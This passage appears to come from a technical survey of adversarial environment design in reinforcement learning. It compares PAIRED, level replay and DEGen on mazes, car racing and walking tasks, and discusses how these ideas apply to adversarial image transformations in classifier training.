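In another experiment, adversaries applied forces to the joints of a hopping robot. Once the limit on these forces had risen to match the robot's own strength, the hostile adversary reduced the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED kept the task feasible.

### Late rewards and collapsed designs

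Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that PAIRED performs worse in practice than its theory suggests. The adversary has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, then infer from that single number which of them helped. It often settled on a narrow set of designs, and its mazes became emptier during training.

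On a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind early. The adversary could then earn regret from very simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After five million steps, the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks, even though the adversary was following its reward.

Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus for the adversary and both agents, and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. They compared the results with a version of prioritized level replay, which draws random mazes and reuses those with high estimated regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes replay as adapting faster than PAIRED, though replay cannot create new levels. The table shows average success on 12 test mazes after training in mazes with 25 blocks.

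| Training | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Replay of random mazes | 64% |

Even with both remedies, the learned adversary only approached the performance of a method that selects from random proposals. In another experiment, Mediratta and colleagues compared learning with search more directly by replacing the adversary with a program that randomly edits mazes and keeps those with high regret, as estimated by the same pair of agents. This search did worse than PAIRED with the entropy bonus in mazes with up to 60 blocks, but better than the original PAIRED on a two-legged walking task.

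Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) retested PAIRED in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. In ordinary mazes, it did about as well as training on random mazes. It did extremely badly when the test mazes required a key because, as in the example, the antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist and never learns to use the key either.

Their own adversary, DEGen, builds only the parts of the maze that come into the agent's view and receives a reward for each one. They also replaced the antagonist with an estimate of regret based on the protagonist's predictions of its own return. The estimate is set to zero for mazes that the protagonist has never solved. The table shows average success on eight test mazes of each type. All the methods except random mazes use the new estimate.

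| Training mazes | No key needed | Key needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 52% |
| Adversary builds the whole maze first | 34% | 8% |
| Replay of random mazes | 92% | 84% |
| DEGen | 96% | 93% |

The adversary that built the whole maze first was much worse than chance, although it used the same estimate of regret and the same learning algorithm as DEGen. Mead and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier rewards and more varied mazes, but they did not separate the two effects. DEGen did only slightly better than replay here and took almost four times as much computing time. Its lead grew when the training mazes were enlarged to 21 by 21 cells, where random search finds useful examples less often. On the same test mazes with a key, agents trained with DEGen then succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 43% for agents trained with replay.

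### What carries over to image transformations

Developers can apply the test with exchanged adversaries directly to images by training several attackers from different random weights and testing the target network against those not used in its training. Populations of attackers are also worth trying when an image has several separate damaging transformations, although the wind farm results suggest that training should use the newest attacker often.

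Regret matters less for most images than for mazes. A good classifier can reach a loss near zero on any image that remains recognizable, so loss and regret are almost the same for those images. They differ when the transformation removes the information needed to identify the label.

Excessive difficulty also does more harm in a simulator than in image classification. An agent that never reaches the goal may receive no reward to learn from, and its failures determine what it experiences next, whereas a classifier still receives the correct label for every image it gets wrong. So although a hopping robot's training collapsed under a hostile adversary, equally hard rotations would not necessarily ruin a classifier.

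The largest difference is the delay in feedback. An attacker that rotates an image gets the resulting loss after one forward pass, and often a gradient too, while a maze designer has to wait until the agents finish their episodes. Some image attackers have a similar delay by design. Zhang and colleagues' policy network, for example, receives only one averaged loss for each complete policy. Scoring each operation separately and more often would be much easier for images than for mazes, and DEGen's results suggest that it could help.
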